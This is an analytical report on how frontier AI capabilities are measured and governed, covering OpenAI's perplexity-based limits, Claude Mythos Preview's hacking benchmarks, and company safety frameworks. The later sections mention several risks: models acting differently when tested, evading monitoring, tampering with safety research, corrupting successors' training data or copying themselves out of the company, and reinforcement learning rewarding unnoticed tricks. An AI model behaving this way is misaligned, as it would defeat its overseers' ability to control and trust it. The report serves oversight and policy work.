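These results conflict with the 39 percent less than they seem to. An S-shaped curve can fit a task on which a straight line fails, and benchmark scores carry more information about skills than a single loss figure. But OpenAI had not published GPT-4's compute, so the agent forecast relied on GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests. Once a model exists, a regulator could use this method to estimate the result of an expensive test from cheaper ones. A forecast made before training also relies on the second equation, which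 assumes that the developer uses roughly the same training recipe as before.

Some forecasters skip the middle step and fit scores directly to compute or to a model's release date. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six one-step and two-step methods for forecasting how well agents perform. They used backtesting, which means forecasting from older data and checking the forecast against known results. Their two-step methods used average benchmark performance or ratings from human comparisons as the middle step, so they didn't need developers' private loss figures.

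Loss has a further weakness as a guide to accuracy, because it also depends on a model's confidence. Suppose one model gives the correct answer to every yes-or-no question a probability of 51 percent. It gets every question right, with a loss of 0.67. Another model gives the correct answer a probability of 99 percent on eight questions out of ten and 30 percent on the other two. It gets only 80 percent right, but its loss is lower, at 0.25. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses this trade-off mathematically and concludes that the model with lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one.

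### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using loss to decide how fast AI development should go. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should adopt perplexity as a shared measure and base safety standards on it. Companies rarely share the losses of their base models (models after pre-training and before any further training), but the essay gave OpenAI's since GPT-3.5, all measured on a fixed set of the company's own code.

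*OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the skills that Pachocki associates with each level. The perplexities below are calculated from the losses.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Skills that came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | below 0.8 | below 2.2 | Large gains in computer security and mathematics |
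| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |

Pachocki argues for using loss, a measure of a model's prediction error, because models soon get nearly every benchmark question right, and the scores then no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. Loss has remained a consistent measure for years, and models have kept gaining new skills as it fell. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of around 0.76, staff began posting solutions to long-open problems one after another in a single chat thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and doubts that methods for monitoring models would improve as quickly.

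The proposal is to set "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. No developer would go past a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to meet an agreed milestone, such as having a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Developers would then move on to the next limit.

Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want developers to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggest using Pachocki's measure.

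The table is not a forecast, because Pachocki matched the skills to the losses after the models existed. Pachocki expects more skills that will change the field to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know which, and suspects that perhaps nobody tests for them today. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, said more sharply that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear where on the scale, in a comment reprinted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). So a falling loss may be a sign that new skills are coming, but people may still be unable to predict which ones.

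### Seven times faster

OpenAI's published losses soon raised a separate concern, that loss was falling faster than before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two joined straight lines to these losses, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that in this fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If compute grew at a steady percentage rate, an ordinary scaling law would predict that the decline slows, because each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss, which keeps shrinking.

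The difference in speed matters a great deal for a system of limits. Going from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70, the top of the range where Pachocki expects the next surprises, would take about two years and nine months at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

The new rate rests on only a few models, though, and has a less dramatic explanation. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years. It then released the model known as Spud in about March 2026, close to the bend in the line, and Brockman described it as two years of research producing results at once. On this reading, OpenAI was catching up and loss will not keep falling so quickly, which seems at least as plausible as a lasting acceleration. The next few models should soon show which explanation is right.

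The measurements may also be imperfect. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, but mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected the figures for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI also concedes that its set of test code is small.

Broad indices of capability do not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, which would affect the indices but not the loss. Until someone tests this, a sevenfold change in how fast loss falls is poor evidence that the growth of skills has changed as much.

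### Anthropic's objections

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool. Loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but Kaplan objects to using it as a limit.

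Loss leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. The Japanese news site oaoage collected Kaplan's examples in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), with OpenAI's losses beside scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

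OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Their losses are practically the same as GPT-4o's, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points lower than o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) also have nearly equal losses, with index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

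Someone who tracks only a model's loss can miss gains in its capabilities. The loss of OpenAI's base models hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's best models rose from 147 in April 2025 (o3) to 155 in December (GPT-5.2 Pro).

Reinforcement learning is probably not the only cause of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning in the same months that they let models compute for longer and write out their reasoning, so the effects are hard to separate. One of the paper's four measures showed no acceleration. That measure allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and the paper suggests that recent training has not focused on that kind of task.

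Kaplan also warns that developers could game a limit. A company can change its model's loss by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test, without making the model less capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights a related worry in Kaplan's post, that developers waiting at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

The most serious objection is that a limit on pre-training would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. A model trained with reinforcement learning learns whatever earns a high score, which can include tricks that the designers of the scoring did not notice. A limit could therefore slow the part of training that developers can forecast best and speed up a part they understand less well.

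Pachocki concedes much of this. Step-by-step reasoning, the essay acknowledges, sharply raises capability without lowering perplexity, and the proposed limits would use other measurements besides loss. Kaplan's objections therefore apply mainly to a limit based on loss alone. Anthropic would rather track general capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but measuring them depends on tests that can become outdated or fail to bring out a skill, and Pachocki turned to loss because of this weakness.

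### Could a law use a loss limit?

A legal trigger for extra duties has to mean the same thing for every company, and loss figures currently do not. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so one can compare how steeply their loss curves fall, but a loss of 0.8 at one company is not comparable to a loss of 0.8 at the other.

Differences between tokenizers also make models' prediction errors harder to compare. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total error of 500. If one model's tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens, that model's loss per token is 2.0 and its perplexity is 7.4. If the other model's tokenizer splits it into 200 tokens, that model's loss per token is 2.5 and its perplexity is 12.2. Taylor and McCoy propose a correction for this in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*. A regulator could also divide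 the total error by the number of characters, which gives 0.5 for both models.

The choice of text is harder to fix. Developers could train on a public text, on purpose or by accident, and their models would then predict it unusually well. A regulator could keep the text secret and run the test itself, but it would still have to decide what to include. Code suits a company that wants to know how well its models will program. But it is a poor choice for a law meant to cover models that could help with biological weapons, since a model could learn a great deal of biology without predicting code any better. The reversals that Lourie and colleagues found suggest that changing the text could change which of two models the law covers.

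Loss reflects improvements in training methods, which the training-compute thresholds in existing laws miss. A developer can also measure loss throughout the run and stop when it reaches a limit, without having to elicit the model's best performance. But anyone can calculate planned compute before training starts, while loss has to be forecast or measured, so a regulator would have to trust a company's scaling law or wait for the measurement.

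Pre-training loss also doesn't capture capabilities gained later. A trigger at a loss of 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, although o3 was the more capable model by Anthropic's index. A base model's loss also stays the same when a customer pays for it to think for an hour instead of a minute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, anticipated this problem for AI law in general. Governments in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China were writing rules on the assumption that progress came from larger pre-training runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. Progress in pre-training has since picked up again, at least at OpenAI, but companies have kept the other methods, so a loss limit would still miss much of what makes a model capable.

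Even if loss could be measured perfectly, lawmakers would have to guess where to set a limit, because nobody knows how low loss can go. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's test were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error. If the minimum were 0.30, the same fall would remove about 17 percent. Small drops in loss near the minimum could therefore bring large changes in skill, and evenly spaced limits would not be equally cautious.

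Requiring developers to report loss would be much easier to defend than banning models whose loss falls below some value. Developers could report each model's loss on a common secret text, along with the loss they forecast before training. If the loss was well below the forecast, or below the lowest so far, the regulator could require a wider search for new skills before anyone used the model. Models that improved through later training would need a separate trigger, such as a large rise on a capability index or a big increase in the compute used for reinforcement learning.

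## Claude Mythos Preview: hacking skill that was not trained for

Anthropic saw early signs during training that Claude Mythos Preview would be very capable in general. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, after an internal safety review. In testing, the model then proved far better at hacking than Anthropic's earlier models, according to the company's report on it, the *System Card* (2026). Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but gave it only to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

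### What Anthropic found

To break into a program, an attacker has to find a flaw in it, called a vulnerability, and then build an exploit, a working way to take advantage of that flaw. Some vulnerabilities are very hard to exploit, so finding one doesn't guarantee a successful attack. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

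That was out of date a month later. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser and Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced one 181 times and got part of the way another 29 times. The test used a stand-in for one part of the browser, without the protective layers that normally contain an attack, so success in the test does not mean that an exploit could take over somebody's computer. In another case, though, Mythos Preview combined four flaws to get past a browser's protective layers.

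The team also ran its models on roughly 1,000 open-source projects, with one try at each of about 7,000 places where an attack might start. It graded the worst crash on a scale from 1, an ordinary crash, to 5, full control of the program. Opus 4.6's highest result was a single crash at level 3. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully updated targets.

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to hack. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which also made the model better at fixing flaws.

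The model needed little help from experts. The team put it in an isolated environment with a program's source code and asked it, in about a paragraph, to find an unknown vulnerability. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file, and another copy checked the reports. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning.

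Outsiders could check little of this at the time because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unrepaired, and Anthropic could not responsibly describe them. It instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which will let it prove later that it already had them. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of cases, but Anthropic had hired the contractors, so independent tests carry more weight.

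### Two checkpoints, two results

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Mythos Preview on hacking puzzles and simulated computer networks. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73 percent of the expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of these before April 2025.

One of the simulated networks, The Last Ones, represents a company's systems. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed to complete the attack on the other network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck on the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure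 provides little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

With only ten attempts, the rise from three successes to six could be luck. Two equally good models that each succeed 45 percent of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the improvement on Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, and a broader comparison by Epoch AI, described below, also suggest that the newer checkpoint was stronger. We can be fairly confident that it was, but much less sure by how much.

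Both networks were easier targets than a well-run company's network. Nobody was defending them, the attacker started with access to the network, and setting off a security alert had no consequences. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against strong defences. However, the tests may also have understated the model's ability, because AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens and performance was still improving as the allowance rose to that limit.

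AISI also measures hacking tasks by how long a human expert needs to complete them, and tracks the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

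### About seven months ahead on building exploits

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single index, the Cyber-ECI. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits. Scores had risen along a fairly straight line since early 2025, and the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90 percent interval, 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval, 1 to 5 months).

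If the old trend had continued, a model with the same score would have arrived around November 2026. Safeguards timed to that trend would have been about seven months late.

The checkpoints also help explain why people disagreed about the model. An early internal version of Mythos Preview scored close to GPT-5.5, and some published comparisons used that version. Critics who saw little difference between the two models were often describing a weaker model than the one Anthropic's partners received.

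In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported a clearer gap on two new, harder academic benchmarks. ExploitBench uses 41 repaired flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine with 21 of them. No other model did so in the same test set-up, though one rival did it twice with its own specialised tools. On ExploitGym, which has 898 repaired flaws in widely used software, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, but the creators of ExploitBench checked the transcripts.

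### Did it get better at finding flaws?

Epoch AI found the evidence on discovering flaws much less clear, partly because every benchmark it knew of for finding them in source code had become too easy to show differences between the best models.

Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities made public was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had also put up to $100 million in usage credits into the partner programme, and OpenAI was funding a similar effort. Some of the increase may therefore have come from people searching much harder, which would uncover more flaws even with an old model.

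Mozilla's figures have the same weakness. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) reports that Mozilla's earlier search with Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws in one version of Firefox, and that an early version of Mythos Preview identified 271 that Mozilla fixed two versions later. The twelvefold difference is hard to dismiss, but showing how much of it came from the model would require a comparison with equal budgets on the same code.

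Sceptics have often cited the curl project, which makes a data-transfer tool found in phones, cars and televisions. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had expected a long list of flaws from a Mythos Preview scan of about 178,000 lines of code. The scan reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of review, the curl team accepted only one as a vulnerability, and rated it low severity. Three of the others were false alarms, and one was a bug that did not affect security. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing".

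Stenberg added that this was only one codebase, and that other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, leaving fewer easy flaws to find. Epoch AI infers that those tools had already caught whatever Mythos Preview could have found.

Later events count against the idea that curl had almost nothing left to find. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg describes hundreds of AI-assisted vulnerability reports arriving within a few months, most of them accurate. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the October release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, including the first of high severity since 2023. By November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. Some of these may have entered the code after May, but the Mythos scan probably missed many. It was a single scan that somebody else ran for the project, so it is hard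 to tell whether the model or the way it was used fell short.

In November Anthropic's free scanning service reported 45 more vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, counted five real ones and 36 ordinary bugs, which suggests the service was good at finding defects but often misjudged whether they were security risks. Anthropic does not officially say which model the service uses, and curl had recently tightened its definition of a vulnerability. Still, the result fits poorly with the 89 percent agreement that Anthropic's contractors reported.

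Another challenge came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the relevant code for two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small, cheap models. All of them detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one fully worked out the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

This is easier than what Mythos Preview did, because someone had already picked out the right few lines from an enormous amount of code. A penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems to find their weaknesses) points out in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* that the OpenBSD prompt also hinted at where the problem was. The same essay describes an experiment in which another security company, Semgrep, gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and other models suitable tools and the files containing the two flaws.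 None of the models found either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function.

Fort also had six models examine the FreeBSD code before and after its repair, three times each. All six reported a flaw in the broken version every time, but only one consistently identified the repaired version as safe. Reports from a tool that flags both versions reveal little about the code, and people would waste a great deal of time checking its false alarms.

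AISLE has since strengthened its case with *System Over Model*, in which a simple program built around small models searched whole codebases and repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw without being told where to look. The sceptics therefore have a good argument that cheap models, used well, can do much of the searching. Their argument about exploits is much weaker, because Fort asked the small models only to reason about an attack, never to carry one out, and concedes that Mythos Preview stands apart in exploitation.

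### Which kind of emergence was it?

Anthropic says it did not "explicitly" train the model for this skill, which leaves open the possibility that other training taught it indirectly. Anthropic trained the model to write and correct programs, and understanding how programs fail is part of knowing how to attack them. Hacking is much closer to that training than predicting reoffending was to the training of the model Ganguli and colleagues tested. Outsiders can't check whether the training data included much material on exploits, because the data are private.

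Some indirect evidence supports the company's account. Its index of general capability rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on when the faster growth is taken to have started, which is consistent with a broad improvement that also raised hacking skill. XBOW, a security company with early access to the model, found that it clearly beat GPT-5.5 at finding flaws in websites when both had only the source code to work from. XBOW takes this as a sign that general skill with code was responsible.

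The change also looked abrupt, partly because an exploit either works or doesn't. Measures that give partial credit show a gentler rise, as expected for multi-step tasks. On The Last Ones, the average went from 16 steps to 22, while complete attacks went from none to three in ten. ExploitBench breaks an exploit into 16 smaller achievements, and Opus 4.6 had already managed some of the intermediate ones. Only Mythos Preview could reliably break out of the engine's protective enclosure, so there seems to have been a real barrier too. But nobody outside Anthropic has seen scores from the many checkpoints between the two models, so outsiders could mistake a steady climb during training for a jump.

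Forecasters were more wrong about the timing than the direction. AISI had already noticed that progress was speeding up, and Epoch AI's trend implied a model this capable within the year. AISI warned that its fitted curve was not a prediction, but the curve still gave governments a reasonable idea of what was coming, though not of how soon. Of the three senses of emergence, the evidence most firmly supports this one, because it depends on neither Anthropic's description of its training nor the choice of an all-or-nothing score.

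### When the tests are too easy

Mythos Preview solved all 35 puzzles that Anthropic used from a benchmark called Cybench, on all ten tries. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for it to separate them, so a model twice as capable would have got the same result.

On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, the score rose from 67 percent for Opus 4.6 to 83 percent for Mythos Preview. On the Firefox test, the same two models went from two working exploits to 181. Anyone who saw only the CyberGym scores would have expected a useful but unremarkable improvement. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated too. Its instructions do not make it very clear that only a crash through the specified flaw counts, and the best models cause some crash at least 95 percent of the time. CyberGym also measures a different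 skill, since making a program crash in a known way requires much less than turning the crash into an attack.

AISI had a similar problem. Only six of the tasks it uses to calculate its trend take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a trend. AISI knows that the model beat the trend, but only roughly by how much.

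Cheng and colleagues say that when Anthropic announced the model, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure it. Two appeared within about six weeks, which is fast for academic work but was too late to inform the decision about release. Anthropic relied instead on searches for unknown flaws in real software, which have no maximum score and which a model cannot pass by remembering published answers. But such searches make poor standard tests because experts must check the results, and once the flaws have been repaired, the next model cannot be given the same test.

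A law that required developers to run a particular benchmark would therefore go out of date quickly, possibly before it took effect. A better law would require developers to show that a much stronger model could have scored higher on each important test. If a test was too easy for that, the developer would have to report the score as a lower bound on the model's ability. Governments would also need to commission difficult tests in advance and keep them secret, since a developer with a finished model has little reason to wait for someone to write a new test.

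### Testing the version that people use

Many proposed laws would require testing before deployment. AISI's first results came from such testing, but on an earlier checkpoint of the model. A government that relied only on those results would have believed that the model could not complete Cooling Tower. AISI concluded that "notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases".

Developers test early versions because trials with human experts take weeks and training continues in the meantime. Anthropic ran its slower biological-weapons trials on an earlier snapshot and used automated tests to argue that the final model had comparable abilities. This method is sensible as long as the automated tests can still detect a difference between the two versions. When both versions score near the maximum, similar scores are weak evidence that they are equally capable, so saturation makes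 the checkpoint problem worse.

Developers should state which checkpoint each published result describes and repeat the most informative tests on the version that people will use. Those repeated tests would still not cover early use inside the company. Anthropic's staff had been using versions of the model for six weeks when the public first heard of it.

### A general improvement with a specific danger

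If general training produced the hacking skill, a developer cannot avoid it by leaving hacking out of the training plan. The developer cannot easily remove the skill either, because defenders need it too. Anthropic instead restricted access to the model, although its written safety policy did not require this. The restriction only delays the spread of such skill. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models of this level to be widely available within six to twelve months.

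A sharp rise in general capability is still a useful warning. Anthropic saw early signs of one during training, and a regulator with the same information could ask for a wide search for dangerous skills before anyone used the model. The search has to be wide because general progress does not spread evenly. Anthropic reported a leap in hacking but judged that the model still fell short of its threshold for help with new kinds of biological weapons. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 on one test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. Testers would not have known from an overall score to expect a leap in one field and a decline in part of another.

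## Company safety frameworks and testing before internal use

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview even though its safety policy did not require it to. In such a policy, usually called a frontier safety framework, a developer says in advance which dangers it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks.

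### From a named danger to a safeguard

A safety framework starts with a danger, such as someone using a model to make a biological weapon. The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the model would need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results.

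Nobody can safely measure directly how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so developers use indirect tests, such as questions about virology or trials in which people plan laboratory work with the model's help. They repeat the tests regularly because both the models and the ways of using them keep improving. Anthropic initially tested every three months, but in 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months so that its staff would not have to rush.

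If a model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. Anthropic's rule also required safeguards when the company had not established that a model was far enough below the threshold. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is appropriate when nobody can forecast which skills a model will have.

The early policy also mentioned a sixfold safety buffer, meaning that a model passing the tests should stay below the threshold even if Anthropic scaled it up six times. In an October 2024 entry in its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish this buffer. The company had no technique for predicting the margin with confidence, but it thought the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. Eighteen months later, Mythos Preview's hacking skill was well above the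 trend.

Frameworks also cover only the dangers somebody has thought to list. The third version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview. The policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems and one for automated research. None covers hacking, the skill that led Anthropic to restrict the model six weeks later. The company used its judgement where the policy had no threshold, but a regulator can't count on every company to do that.

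### Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it had not yet determined whether the model needed them, and it kept testing after the launch. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 with the ordinary protections.

Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under ASL-2, it trained models to refuse dangerous requests and guarded the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 is meant to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers.

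Part of ASL-3 limits what users can get out of the model. Separate AI systems called classifiers scan users' requests and the model's answers in real time, and block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and uses what they find to train better classifiers. The safeguards are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably get long chains of dangerous instructions out of a model. The safeguards do not try to stop someone from looking up a single well-known fact, such as the formula for sarin.

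The rest protects the weights through more than 100 security controls. For instance, two people have to approve access to the weights, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The limit works because the weights are so large. If they filled a terabyte and the connection allowed ten megabits a second, a thief would need more than nine days to copy them, which would give the security team time to notice.

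This worked quite well as a way of acting under uncertainty. Anthropic said the classifiers required only a moderate amount of extra computing, though they sometimes block legitimate questions. It could also relax the safeguards if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. But caution was fairly easy here because Anthropic did not have to delay a model for a year or give up a product.

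### Dropping the promise to pause

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped this as a unilateral commitment.

In its explanation, Anthropic (2026) put much of the blame on the thresholds themselves. The company had hoped that crossing one would be a clear event that would help it persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that it was high. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results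 were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, stronger models are available.

Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly and that it could not meet the highest safeguards alone. It cited a report from the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. One executive also cited competition, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", the news site Semafor reported.

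The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic publishes safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it has a highly capable model and is well ahead of everyone else, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has that lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. In the more likely case of a close race in which some developers are careless, it promises no delay. A later revision made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

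In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some conclude no laboratory's safety promises are worth much. Anthropic has a reasonable argument that if one careful company stops while others continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may be no safer. But Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the rule. A promise doesn't bind a company much if the company can rewrite it before it becomes hard to keep. The framework did lead Anthropic to build better safeguards, as one can reasonably expect of a voluntary policy, but it is much less reasonable to expect such a policy to make a company stop.

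### Why a failed attempt proves little

Tests can rarely rule out a capability, because testers may not have elicited the model's best performance. In a 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its tests had omitted basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, but such omissions can matter a lot. For example, a model that succeeds on 5 percent of attempts will nearly always fail a test that allows one try, but an attacker who can recognise a working answer can keep trying. Over 20 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent.

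A negative result can go out of date once customers give the model tools or train it further. Some models may also act differently when they detect a test, so good behaviour during testing is weaker evidence than it appears.

Sometimes the tests are too easy, as several were for Mythos Preview. In June 2026 the evaluator METR gave a later model, Claude Mythos 5, 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR (2026) had hoped to find an upper bound on the model's capabilities quickly, but could not because it had too few hard tasks ready. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on mistakes it had seen the model make, the trend from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. This is a sensible way to reach a best guess, but extrapolating from the trend is least reliable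 when a model departs from it.

No single test could establish whether a model had reached Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which is the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview fell short of this threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model". The model's capabilities had risen faster than the earlier trend, and the company judged that factors other than AI's own contribution to the research were the cause. Outsiders would need to see a great deal of the company's internal work to check that judgment.

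### A day of review, then weeks of use

Testing before public release does not cover the earlier period when a developer's own staff use the model, often with more access than any customer would get. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for research, model training and security work, sometimes with little human involvement. A model used this way could do harm even if it were never released. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) considers possibilities such as a model tampering with safety research, corrupting its successors' training data or copying itself out of the company.

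Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before opening an early version to wide internal use. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. The model passed, but Anthropic later reported that the most worrying behaviour had appeared only in monitored internal use.

A short review can miss rare behaviour. If a model does something alarming once in 100,000 tasks, a review of 10,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of finding nothing, while staff who give the model a million tasks will encounter the behaviour about ten times. A review before internal use is still worthwhile because it can catch common problems before they do damage. But companies should then roll the model out gradually, with close monitoring and limited permissions, rather than give staff unrestricted access immediately.

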